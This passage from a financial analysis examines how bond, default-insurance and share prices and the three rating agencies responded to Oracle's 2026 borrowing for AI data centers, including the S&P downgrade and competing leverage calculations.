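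Vendor financing can also make free cash flow look better than it is. Under US accounting rules, a buyer that pays a supplier well after delivery generally records the payments as debt repayments rather than capital expenditure, and free cash flow excludes debt repayments. If Oracle's arrangements fall under this rule, chips it receives in FY2027 and pays for in FY2029 would not reduce free cash flow in either year, and Oracle would already owe suppliers some of the $30 billion it hopes to have in FY2029.

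In the November statement, Oracle said its vendor financing was "in place" and described any further talks with vendors as "just additional options". It did not give the amount, interest rate or repayment dates. A $5 billion vendor loan due in 2030 would hardly affect the targets, but a $30 billion loan due in 2028 would have to be repaid just as Oracle's free cash flow was meant to turn positive. The October cap does not limit how much Oracle can borrow from vendors.

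## How bond, share and default-insurance prices responded

Oracle's lenders liked the February plan more than its shareholders did. On Monday 2 February, the first trading day after the announcement, Oracle's existing bonds rallied and insurance against its default became cheaper, while its shares rose in the morning but closed lower. By early December, however, the insurance cost more than twice as much as before the plan, and the shares had at one point closed at about $101, down from $164.58 on the last trading day before the announcement.

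### Orders for the February notes

Reports of peak orders for Oracle's $25 billion of notes differ slightly. The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, gives $126 billion, and TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* gives about $129 billion. Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* gives the most detailed count, $129.45 billion, which matches the sum of its figures for the eight tranches. All three totals exceed the previous record of $125 billion, which Meta set in October 2025.

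| Notes due | Sold | Peak orders | Final orders | Fall in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (floating rate) | 0.50 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 25% |
| 2029 | 3.00 | 12.20 | 12.05 | 1% |
| 2031 | 3.50 | 15.75 | 14.27 | 9% |
| 2033 | 3.00 | 16.60 | 13.65 | 18% |
| 2036 | 5.00 | 25.40 | 23.00 | 9% |
| 2046 | 2.25 | 15.10 | 10.30 | 32% |
| 2056 | 5.00 | 24.20 | 20.50 | 15% |
| 2066 | 2.75 | 17.40 | 12.77 | 27% |
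| Total | 25.00 | 129.45 | 108.64 | 16% |

Orders fell because the banks lowered the return they were offering. In a bond sale, the banks first suggest a fairly generous spread over Treasuries, collect orders, and then reduce the spread as far as they think investors will accept. Oracle's banks cut the spread on every fixed-rate tranche by 30 basis points, taking the 40-year notes from 225 to 195. Investors withdrew about $21 billion of orders, including almost a third of those for the 20-year notes.

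The final $108.64 billion of orders still overstates how much investors wanted to lend. When a sale is popular, each investor receives only part of its order, so investors ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $50 million of notes and expects to get a quarter of its order will ask for $200 million. If every investor did the same, $100 billion of orders would represent $25 billion of real demand, the amount Oracle was selling.

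Large orders also reflect how much cash bond funds have to invest. On the same day, the energy equipment maker GE Vernova sold $2.6 billion of bonds and drew orders for 8.2 times that amount, compared with 4.3 times for Oracle. A banker told Informa Connect that Oracle's orders showed "a lot of liquidity out there looking for a home". Oracle's September 2025 bond sale had attracted orders of almost five times the amount on offer, but those bonds lost value over the next few months.

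### The rally in Oracle's older bonds

The change in the price of Oracle's existing bonds is better evidence, because it reflects actual trades. TwentyFour, which manages bond funds, put the spread on the 10-year bonds at about 175 basis points before the announcement. Spreads then narrowed by around 30 basis points across all maturities. On a 30-year bond, that raises the price by roughly 4%.

A company selling a lot of new bonds usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds. IFR reported that Oracle did so, but Informa Connect calculated that it paid an average of 0.86 basis points less than its existing bonds implied. The two accounts may describe different stages of the sale. The banks first suggested a spread of 175 basis points for the 10-year notes, which was generous once the existing bonds had rallied to a spread of about 140. Oracle ended up paying 145, and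 Informa Connect attributed the remaining difference of about 5 basis points to the new notes' later repayment date, so Oracle paid almost no premium.

The rally made up less than half of the earlier losses. Spreads on the September 2025 bonds had widened by 60 to 80 basis points since Oracle sold them. The spread on the 40-year bond from that sale started at 137 basis points and was still 192 after the rally. IFR estimated that holders of the September bonds still had paper losses of more than $1 billion, about 6% of what they had lent. TwentyFour put the average spread for US companies rated in the BBB range at about 95 basis points, so even on a very good day Oracle paid about 50 basis points more than a typical company with a similar rating.

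The price of Oracle's five-year CDS fell 17% that Monday, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*. If the price had stayed near its late-January level of 160 basis points until then, it fell by about 27 basis points. Some bond investors had expected Oracle to borrow $40 to $60 billion in 2026, The Star reported, so they were relieved that it planned to borrow $25 billion and then stop. Meta's bonds also gained slightly, and their spreads narrowed by about three basis points, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported.

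### Why the shares fell on the same day

Oracle's shares rose about 2% to $168 in early trading, then closed at $160.06, a fall of 2.7%. (Press accounts range from 2.5% to 2.8%, but the closing prices settle the matter.)

Lenders and shareholders can disagree about the same news because new equity protects lenders partly at shareholders' expense. As an invented example, suppose a company owes $100 billion and has an equal chance of being worth $80 billion or $200 billion. It then sells $25 billion of new shares and keeps the cash.

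| | If the company is worth 80 | If it is worth 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive, without the new shares | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Shareholders receive, without the new shares | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Lenders receive, with the new shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shareholders receive, with the new shares | 5 | 125 | 65 |

Shareholders put in $25 billion, but the value of their shares rises by only $15 billion. The other $10 billion is a gain in the value of the lenders' debt, which would now be repaid even in the bad case. If the new shareholders pay a fair price, the existing shareholders bear the whole $10 billion loss.

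For Oracle this effect was probably small. The fall in the shares that Monday cut its market value by about $13 billion. Oracle had about $95 billion of bonds in the main US index of investment-grade debt, and a rally of 30 basis points would have raised their value by perhaps $2 to $3 billion, far less than shareholders lost.

News about OpenAI probably mattered more. The report that Nvidia might back away from investing in OpenAI had come out that weekend, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the money was "never a commitment". At noon on Monday, while its shares were still up, Oracle posted on X that the Nvidia deal had "zero impact" on its financial relationship with OpenAI and that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise funds.

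The shares began falling within minutes of the post, according to Roytburg. Investors already knew about the Nvidia report when the market opened, so the timing suggests the post itself alarmed them. Alex Kolicich, a venture capitalist, called it "literally bank-run language".

Oracle was also marketing its convertible stock that day. Hedge funds that buy convertibles usually sell the company's ordinary shares short at the same time to reduce their risk, and IFR lists such funds among the buyers. Their selling may have pushed the share price down, whatever they thought of Oracle.

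The shares fell another 14.7% by the end of the week, to $136.48. This larger fall is harder to blame on the plan, which investors had known about since Sunday. Alphabet and Amazon said that week that their 2026 capital expenditure could reach $185 billion and $200 billion respectively, which may have renewed doubts about AI spending as a whole.

### From March to the July downgrade

The relief among lenders lasted less than two months. On 27 March, Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) closed at 198.18 basis points, a record at the time, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. That was well above their level before the February plan.

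TwentyFour argued in February that Oracle's bonds were weak mainly because investors feared Oracle would issue many more, and much less because they doubted the business. Oracle sold no bonds between February and November, but its CDS still rose to a record, so fear of new bonds cannot have been the only problem. Two Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid, expected the spread on the 40-year notes to narrow over time, to as little as 175 basis points, but Morgan Stanley's more cautious credit analysts proved more accurate.

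Investors were also growing warier of other technology companies' debt. When Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in April, orders peaked at $96 billion, and the company paid higher spreads on nearly all of the bonds than it had in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

As of early July, Oracle's shares had fallen on 18 of the previous 22 trading days, by 赵's count. The slide began about a week before the results and fundraising plan of 10 June, so that news does not fully explain it. In late June, Oracle led a fall in hardware stocks after news that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Oracle's share sales, which began in mid-June, probably contributed to the decline.

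The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen before Standard & Poor's cut the company's rating in July. On a Friday shortly after the downgrade, it rose about 10 basis points to 198.23, which was 0.05 basis points above the March record. Technology shares fell the same day because investors feared that Kimi K3, a new Chinese AI model, would compete with OpenAI's products. Buyers and sellers of default insurance seem to have judged Oracle about as risky in March as after the downgrade.

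### The September scare over Project Jupiter

On 24 September, investors learned that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, its planned campus in New Mexico. A force majeure provision excuses or delays a party's contractual obligations after events outside its control. According to *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026), the notice reserved Oracle's right to delay lease payments without canceling the lease. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

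Spreads on notes financing data centers leased to Oracle jumped that morning, then fell partway back by the end of the day. The price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt also rose. Peck reported that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

The price of 77 cents reflects the higher return that investors demanded by September. It does not mean they expected to lose 23% of their money. The bonds pay about 6% interest a year on their face value, so someone who buys at 77 cents, holds them until 2055 and receives every payment will earn about 8% a year. Some of the increase in the return investors demanded may have come from higher interest rates generally.

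Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought the notice showed that Oracle had become worried enough about the project to want legal protection, but Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour, pointed out that nobody wants to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet. Delayed rent leaves Oracle with more cash to pay its own bondholders, but it also delays the income that is supposed to repay the banks that lent $18 billion to Jupiter's developers.

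### Sharp moves in October and November

In late September, Oracle's shares were down about 30% for the year at roughly $136, almost the same price as in the first week of February. They became much more volatile in the autumn. *Oracle debt yields near 9 percent as shares slide* (Mark, 2026) reports that the shares fell nearly 9% in mid-October, in a wider technology selloff after high inflation figures, and that some Oracle debt yielded almost 9%. This blog post is not a strong source, but the yield is plausible because Oracle had to offer 8.65% on its 20-year notes two weeks later.

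On 28 October, the day Oracle capped its future fundraising and forecast $30 billion of free cash flow for FY2029, its shares rose by as much as 14%. Dina reported that before that day they had been down 33% for the year, which implies a price of about $131. By Friday 30 October they had lost the entire gain and were at $130.67, although Oracle's forecast had not changed.

The following Monday, Oracle began selling the $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes. Its shares fell 8.8% to $119.22, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文为AI扩张筹资200亿美元，股价却跌近9%* (2026). The discount on the new shares explains little of the fall. Selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each, after a close of $130.67, cost existing shareholders about $1.3 billion. The fall reduced Oracle's market value by around $34 billion, assuming it had about 3 billion shares.

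Investors had also known the size and even split of the fundraising since the previous Wednesday. Rob Oliver, an analyst at Baird, said the sale seemed to be "exactly what they previewed" and that he could not see why the market was so upset (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*). The shares rebounded 6% the next morning, to $125.81. The offer price was only 2.7% below Monday's close.

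Oracle's shares fell 8.5% to $101.19 on 20 November, according to 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026). Technology stocks also fell broadly that day. The S&P 500 lost 3.7%, the main index of chip makers lost 10.7% and Nvidia lost about 14%. After the close, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, and its shares recovered about 3.5% in after-hours trading.

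A few days later the shares were at around $109, about 6% below the $116 offer price (Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Investors Who Bought The November Share Offering Are Now Underwater*). But the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default kept rising, and 东方财富网 reported on 25 November that it had gone up 17 basis points to a record 356 (2026, *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位*). Any reassurance from the statement was therefore limited to shareholders. Insurance on SpaceX's debt also reached a record that week, so the worry was not only about Oracle (Duprey, 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*).

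On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. The spread on Oracle's credit default swaps rose 21 basis points to 384.87, a figure also given in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). Neither account mentions an Oracle announcement that day that would explain these moves.

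### Turning a CDS price into a chance of default

A CDS price can be converted into a rough yearly chance of default:

chance of default per year = CDS price ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

Traders usually assume a recovery rate of 40%, meaning that lenders would get back 40% of their money after a default. Suppose an investor sells insurance on $100 of Oracle's debt for $3 a year, a price of 300 basis points. If Oracle defaults, the seller pays the $60 that lenders lose. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

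The table applies this to Oracle's five-year CDS. The December 2025 price comes from *Oracle's 5-year CDS surges to 139 bps* (2025). The last column assumes the same chance of default every year, so a 5% annual chance becomes 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, over five years.

| Date | CDS price, in basis points | Implied chance of default per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | 1.3% | 6% |
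| 11 December 2025 | 139 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 27 January 2026 | 160 | 2.7% | 13% |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 198 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Reported 25 November 2026 | 356 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 6.4% | 28% |

The price in late November 2026 was more than four times the price in mid-November 2025. The prices come from several data companies, whose figures can differ by a few basis points on the same day, too little to matter much for an increase this large.

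These percentages overstate the chance of default that investors expect. Sellers of default insurance want to make a profit, and they want a larger one if they would probably have to pay out when they are already losing money. If Oracle defaulted, it would probably be during a collapse in AI spending, which would also hurt the sellers' other investments. A seller who thought Oracle had a 2% yearly chance of default would expect to pay out $1.20 a year on $100 of debt. At the price on 4 December, the seller would collect $3.85, and the other $2.65 would be payment for taking the risk.

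Demand from buyers, such as banks hedging their construction loans, also raises the price. TwentyFour expected investors to use the swaps to bet on OpenAI too, since it has no publicly traded shares. Companies with Oracle's credit rating have historically defaulted at a rate well below 1% a year. Oracle may be riskier than most of them, but 6.4% is still a poor estimate of what investors expect.

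The recovery rate is also a guess. The 4 December price would imply a 4.8% yearly chance of default if lenders recovered 20% of what they were owed, and 9.6% if they recovered 60%. In October, *Credit Default Swaps for Oracle, Broadcom, and Nvidia continue to widen out* (Mark, 2026) gave Oracle a "default probability" of 23% without stating the assumptions behind it. If that figure covers five years and assumes 40% recovery, it is equivalent to about 5% a year, and reading it as a one-year forecast would overstate the risk more than fourfold.

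### What the prices can and cannot measure

Oracle's five-year notes yielded 4.99% when it sold them in February, and its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December. At the December yield, $10 billion of new five-year debt would cost Oracle $348 million a year more in interest than at the February yield. The increase does not affect the notes Oracle has already sold, which have fixed rates except for one small tranche. If Oracle keeps to its October cap, higher rates will affect it mainly when it refinances old debt or negotiates credit with suppliers.

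Prices are much weaker evidence about whether the data centers will pay for themselves. Lenders care about whether Oracle can repay them, and its database business could keep funding repayments even if the new sites lost money. Or the sites could be profitable over 15 years but Oracle could still default if OpenAI paid late when nobody would lend to Oracle.

Shareholders have more reason to care about the sites' profits, but the share price also depends on interest rates, how much new stock investors expect Oracle to sell, and investors' mood about AI in general. On 28 October shareholders briefly valued Oracle at about $50 billion more than the day before, and by Friday they had changed their minds, though they had no new rent figures from the data centers on either day.

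## How the rating agencies judged Oracle

All three big rating agencies still rated Oracle investment grade in early December 2026, so Oracle had achieved one of the main aims of its February plan. Moody's (Baa2) and Fitch (BBB) kept Oracle two notches above junk throughout the year. Standard & Poor's (S&P) cut its rating to BBB- in July, one notch above junk.

On its December 2025 earnings call, Oracle had called keeping an investment-grade rating a "foundational principle".

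### How an agency decides on a rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Each rating comes with an outlook. A negative outlook means the agency sees a real chance of a downgrade, usually within a year or two, and a stable outlook means it expects no change.

The most important number is usually leverage, which is debt divided by EBITDA (a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). A company with $40 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA has leverage of 4 times. Leverage above 4 times is a sign of financial strain, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, an August 2026 Reuters analysis. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all had leverage below 1.

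The agencies adjust both debt and EBITDA, but not all in the same way. S&P generally subtracts a company's cash from its debt, while Moody's generally does not. A 17-year lease commits a company to fixed payments much as a loan does, so agencies usually count leases as debt once the leases begin. David Gonzales of Moody's noted that leasing also makes a company less flexible, because it can't sell or borrow against a data center it doesn't own.

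Counting all $5 billion of Oracle's mandatory convertible stock as debt would raise its leverage from 4.3 to 4.5 times FY2026 earnings. S&P seems to have counted at least part of the stock as equity, since it named the convertible as one reason its leverage forecast for Oracle had improved.

Besides leverage, the agencies consider whether a company will generate cash over the next few years and how heavily it depends on a few customers. They also publish triggers, the conditions under which they might change a rating. In February, Fitch said it might take negative action on Oracle's rating if leverage stayed above 3.5 times, or above 4 times with rents included. Triggers leave the agencies some discretion, and Fitch decides how long leverage can stay above those levels before it considers acting.

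### Main rating actions since July 2025

| Date | Agency | Action | Rating and outlook afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | S&P | Outlook lowered | BBB, negative |
| 28 July 2025 | Moody's | Outlook lowered | Baa2, negative |
| 13 October 2025 | Fitch | Rating affirmed | BBB, stable |
| December 2025 | Moody's | Rating affirmed | Baa2, negative |
| February 2026 | All three | Ratings unchanged after the plan | S&P: BBB, negative. Moody's: Baa2, negative. Fitch: BBB, stable |
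| 9 July 2026 | S&P | Downgrade | BBB-, stable |
| 2 November 2026 | Moody's | Rating affirmed | Baa2, negative |
| 2 November 2026 | Fitch | Rating affirmed | BBB, stable |

Fitch had already cut Oracle to BBB in November 2022, after Oracle borrowed to buy Cerner, a health-records company, and well before the AI building program. The agency's announcement, *Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved* (2022), listed leverage below 3 times as one possible reason for an upgrade. Fitch's outlook was negative after the downgrade but was stable again by October 2025.

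S&P and Moody's both changed their outlooks on Oracle to negative in July 2025, two months before investors learned the size of the OpenAI contract. Moody's expected leverage to stay high and free cash flow to become "increasingly negative", according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025) reported that Moody's flagged several risks in the new contracts in September but left the rating unchanged. Moody's reaffirmed the rating in December, after Oracle disclosed $248 billion of future leases, according to Wealth Professional.

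Fitch was less worried, forecasting in *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) that leverage would approach 3.5 times in FY2026 and then decline. Just before the February announcement, only Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Client FAQs*.

Neither agency restored a stable outlook in response to the February plan. Moody's wrote that month that none of Oracle's competitors was "as leveraged or cash flow negative" at the start of its building program. It thought Oracle's leverage might approach 5 times for a while.

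### What Moody's and Fitch said about the November raise

Moody's and Fitch reviewed Oracle on 2 November, the day it began selling $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes. Both left Oracle's ratings unchanged and gave the new notes the same rating as the old ones.

Fitch was the less worried of the two agencies. According to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fitch expected Oracle's $37 billion or more of cash and securities, plus the new $20 billion, to cover its near-term spending. It also expected free cash flow to turn clearly positive in FY2029, as spending fell and revenue passed $180 billion. If Fitch meant FY2029 revenue, that forecast is fairly optimistic, because steady growth toward Oracle's own FY2030 target would produce only about $166 billion that year.

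Moody's was less confident and kept its negative outlook because of the size of Oracle's AI infrastructure spending, uncertainty over how Oracle would finance it, and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI. It estimated that the infrastructure could cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased buildings, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Oracle's adjusted leverage was above 4 times.

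Moody's also put free cash flow for the year to August 2026 at minus $35 billion, while Oracle's figures add up to minus $28.7 billion. The difference roughly equals Oracle's dividends, which Moody's normally subtracts.

Lindsay Tyler, the Morgan Stanley credit analyst, warned in the summer that a second agency might cut Oracle to the lowest investment grade by the end of the year. That had not happened by early December, but Moody's had had a negative outlook on Oracle for 16 months.

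### The S&P downgrade of 9 July 2026

S&P lowered Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB- and its short-term rating, which applies to debts due within about a year, from A-2 to A-3. In a report quoted by PPC Land, a news site for marketers, S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required" to expand Oracle's AI business.

S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on capital expenditure in FY2027, but Oracle now forecast $90 to $95 billion. S&P attributed most of the increase to more expensive components and new contracts. It raised its forecast for the year's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even after counting customer prepayments.

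S&P was reacting to where it thought Oracle was heading and to a change in the kind of company it was rating. Leverage alone doesn't explain the timing. Andrew Chang, an S&P analyst, put actual leverage in May at 3.6 times. S&P expected it to reach about 4.5 times in FY2027, above the trigger of 4 times for a BBB company, but its earlier forecast, made before it accounted for Oracle's equity sales, had been higher, at 4.8 times.

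Cloud infrastructure made up 27% of Oracle's revenue in FY2026, and S&P expected it to reach almost 60% by FY2028. Oracle would then depend less on steady income from software, and S&P considered the cloud infrastructure business's path to profitability uncertain.

S&P also called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle, The Decoder reported in *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. S&P thought OpenAI's ability to pay depended on continued enthusiasm for AI and on its models staying among the best. If a large customer failed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the spare capacity for their own services, but Oracle would have far fewer uses for it.

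New competitors might also make it harder for Oracle to find replacement customers. SpaceX had begun leasing computing power to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thought Meta might do something similar. S&P expected Oracle to do worse than other hyperscalers in a downturn.

S&P nevertheless gave the lower rating a stable outlook, because it expected profits to improve as data centers opened. It said it could cut Oracle again, which would mean junk, if:

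- it expected leverage to stay above 4.5 times
- it came to believe that Oracle was not on a path to positive free cash flow by FY2029
- it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry

Oracle has very little room under the leverage condition. Chang expected leverage to peak at 4.4 times over the next two fiscal years. If debt matched that forecast but EBITDA fell 2.2% short, leverage would be 4.5 times, though S&P would still have to decide that it was likely to stay there. The condition about the AI industry is looser, and S&P could invoke it even if Oracle met all its own targets.

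S&P considered an upgrade unlikely within two years. Oracle would have to produce cash consistently and bring leverage down to around 3.5 times.

The stable outlook also depended on Oracle's willingness to sell more shares. S&P expected it to raise more capital over the next two to three years, and to issue equity after 2026 if the rating came under pressure. But in October Oracle capped its new fundraising through FY2030, and it reached that cap in November. If leverage rises too far, Oracle may have to break the cap or lose its rating, unless it can cut spending quickly enough.

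### Calculating leverage with and without leases

Published estimates of Oracle's leverage range from less than 3 times to more than 9. Most of that range can come from a single set of accounts. In FY2026, according to Oracle, operating income was $20.6 billion, depreciation was $7.6 billion and amortization was $1.7 billion, so:

EBITDA = 20.6 + 7.6 + 1.7 = $29.9 billion

On 31 May 2026, Oracle had $129.5 billion of borrowings and $31.9 billion of cash and securities. It had another $37.9 billion of liabilities for leases already in force, and $260 billion of leases that had not begun.

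Counting leases as debt while also deducting rent from earnings would count the rent twice, so the rows with leases add Oracle's $2.8 billion operating lease cost back to earnings. The row on stock pay also adds back $4.8 billion of employee compensation that Oracle paid in shares rather than cash. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| What the calculation includes | Debt | Earnings | Leverage |
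|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowings, minus cash | 97.6 | 29.9 | 3.3 times |
| Borrowings | 129.5 | 29.9 | 4.3 times |
| Borrowings and current leases, minus cash, with stock pay added back | 135.5 | 37.5 | 3.6 times |
| Borrowings and current leases, minus cash | 135.5 | 32.7 | 4.1 times |
| Borrowings and current leases | 167.4 | 32.7 | 5.1 times |
| Borrowings and all leases at present value, minus cash | 299.3 | 32.7 | 9.2 times |
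| Borrowings and all leases, with future leases at full value | 427.4 | 32.7 | 13.1 times |

The present value assumes equal payments over 17 years, discounted at 5.7% a year, which turns $260 billion into about $164 billion.

The plain ratio of borrowings to EBITDA matches Ranganathan's figure of 4.3 times. The calculation with stock pay added back matches Chang's estimate of 3.6 times. S&P generally makes all of those adjustments, so this calculation is probably close to its method, though S&P may make other adjustments too. Chalfin and Pugh's low estimate of 2.8 times is net of cash and is for November 2025, before Oracle borrowed the $25 billion in February.

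PPC Land writes that S&P added the $260 billion of future leases to its debt figure. S&P can't have added the full amount, because the leases alone would then be nearly seven times Oracle's EBITDA, even with stock pay and rent added back. S&P more likely will add the leases to debt as the buildings open, which may partly explain why it forecasts rising leverage.

Whether an agency subtracts cash from debt also determines whether the November raise increased or reduced Oracle's leverage. Based on May's earnings, the $10 billion of notes added about 0.3 times to leverage before subtracting cash. After subtracting cash, the raise lowered leverage by about 0.3 times, because Oracle took in $20 billion and owed only $10 billion more. That reduction will disappear as Oracle spends the money.

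### Kevin Koharki: the numbers don't support the rating

In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Kevin Koharki (2026), who teaches accounting at Purdue University, takes most of his evidence from S&P itself. He quotes a call on 13 July in which S&P said Oracle and SpaceX were "both no doubt outliers" among investment-grade companies. S&P acknowledged that Oracle's current financial measures were not investment grade, but kept the investment-grade rating because it expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow" in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts.

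Koharki and S&P therefore agree about Oracle's condition in 2026. They disagree about whether a rating should rest on forecasts of its condition several years later, and Koharki has a good point. S&P had just raised its forecast of the following year's capital expenditure by almost 60%, and described itself as "playing catch up". An agency that underestimated the next year's spending by more than $30 billion cannot be very sure about cash flow in FY2029. S&P also said that the new business had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors, which makes the later years even harder to predict.

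Koharki's argument about interest is weaker. S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412% between FY2022 and FY2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271%. Koharki says this can happen only if Oracle's interest rates fall substantially, which would be odd for a company in worsening condition. But S&P's forecast almost certainly counts leases as debt. Oracle owed about $76 billion in May 2022, and a 412% increase in borrowings alone would bring that to almost $390 billion, nearly three times what it owed in late 2026. Companies record the cost of many leases as rent instead of interest, so debt that includes leases could easily grow faster than interest expense.

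Sources also differ on the deadline for S&P's cash flow condition. Koharki says the rating could come under pressure if free cash flow isn't positive in 2028, while PPC Land gives the deadline as FY2029, which runs from June 2028 to May 2029. The difference matters because Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of FY2028, so it could meet that target and still have negative free cash flow for the full year.

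### Rod Dubitsky: leverage of 9.3 times

*AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) is harsher, putting Oracle's leverage at 9.3 times and its proper rating six notches lower, around B or CCC, which is deep in junk. Dubitsky also notes that he warned in December 2025 that Oracle might become the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk. S&P's downgrade seven months later moved Oracle closer to junk.

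His figure is close to the 9.2 times in the table, which includes every lease Oracle has signed. The trouble with such a ratio is that it counts the rent on buildings that have not opened but none of the income they will bring in. Suppose the new sites earned just enough to cover their own rent, about $15.3 billion a year. Earnings before rent would rise to $48 billion and leverage would fall to 6.2 times, even though the sites had made no profit. (Oracle would also need chips for those sites, and borrowing to buy them would push the ratio back up.)

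Dubitsky compares his leverage figure of 9.3 times, which includes all of Oracle's future leases, with a limit of 3 times for an investment-grade company. The rating agencies use narrower definitions of debt for their limits, and both S&P and Fitch allow Oracle more than 3 times. A fair comparison would use other companies' leverage, also calculated with all future leases.

Still, the leases are binding, and the ratio of 3.6 times leaves most of them out. If OpenAI stopped paying and nobody took its place, Oracle would owe the rent without the expected income, and 9 times would describe its position better than 3.6. Dubitsky calculates that the building program would fall $172 billion short if customers paid 75% of what they have promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25%. By linear extrapolation, the shortfall would almost disappear if they paid in full. His case for a junk rating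 therefore depends much more on customers failing to pay than on any particular leverage ratio.

He is right that S&P relaxed its standards. In July 2025 its trigger for cutting Oracle from BBB was leverage of 3.5 times, and S&P had raised it to 4 times by the time of the downgrade. Chang's estimate for May, 3.6 times, was already above the older trigger. The new limit of 4.5 times isn't a further relaxation, since it applies to a lower rating.

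Dubitsky also mocks S&P for saying in November that it was keeping Oracle at investment grade partly because of the company's "commitment" to staying there. Any company can promise that, but Oracle had backed its promise with $35 billion of equity in 2026, some of it at prices shareholders disliked. That is decent evidence of Oracle's past intentions, though the October cap makes it a weaker guide to what the company would do next time.

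### The case for rating Oracle on future earnings

The agencies have a reasonable argument for looking ahead. A company borrows before its data centers earn anything, so a ratio based on last year's earnings makes any company that builds quickly look weak. At the end of May, Oracle had $40 billion of equipment that was not yet in use. Excluding an equal amount of borrowing would reduce its leverage from 4.3 to 3.0 times.

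The hypothetical site from the earlier sections shows the same effect. If Oracle borrows the full $20 billion for chips, the site has debt but no EBITDA until it opens. It then earns $5.5 billion a year after rent and running costs, so the debt is 3.6 times EBITDA, even though the contract and the customer are the same as before.

Oracle also has signed contracts for the revenue, unlike a developer that builds before finding tenants. S&P saw the growing backlog as a sign of strong demand, particularly because customers kept signing after Oracle began asking them to pay in advance. The prepayments also made S&P more confident that Oracle would manage its finances carefully.

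S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative cash flow at all six of the largest hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027, so it no longer sets Oracle apart from its competitors. Except for SpaceX, the others began with far less debt relative to their earnings, so they can withstand poor returns on their investments for longer.

EBITDA also makes a company that rents out chips look financially stronger than it is, because it leaves out depreciation. A pipeline company's lender can wait decades to be repaid, but Oracle expects its servers to last six years. The hypothetical site would need the cash from nearly four years of its five-year contract to repay the $20 billion, before any interest. Leverage of 3.6 times is therefore riskier here than for a company with longer-lasting equipment.

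And contracted revenue runs out long before the leases do. Chang called that mismatch an "absolutely key risk".

Oracle itself reportedly aims for net debt below 3.5 times EBITDA by FY2029. In May 2026, its borrowings minus cash were 3.3 times EBITDA, or 4.1 times with current leases included, so how demanding the target is depends on whether it includes leases.

### What a fall to junk would do

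Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index in July, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). Funds that track the index hold Oracle's bonds automatically and would have to sell them if Oracle dropped out.

One more cut by S&P would not remove Oracle from Bloomberg's index. The index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, which would still be BBB if S&P rated Oracle junk. Oracle would be removed only if Moody's or Fitch also cut it by two notches. But some funds and insurers set stricter rules and might sell after a single junk rating. Investors would also try to sell before everyone else had to. Tyler considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

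The direct effect on Oracle's existing interest bill would be small, because most of its notes pay fixed rates. A few loans do have interest rates tied to its rating:

| Loan | Amount | Margin over the benchmark rate | Most that downgrades could add per year |
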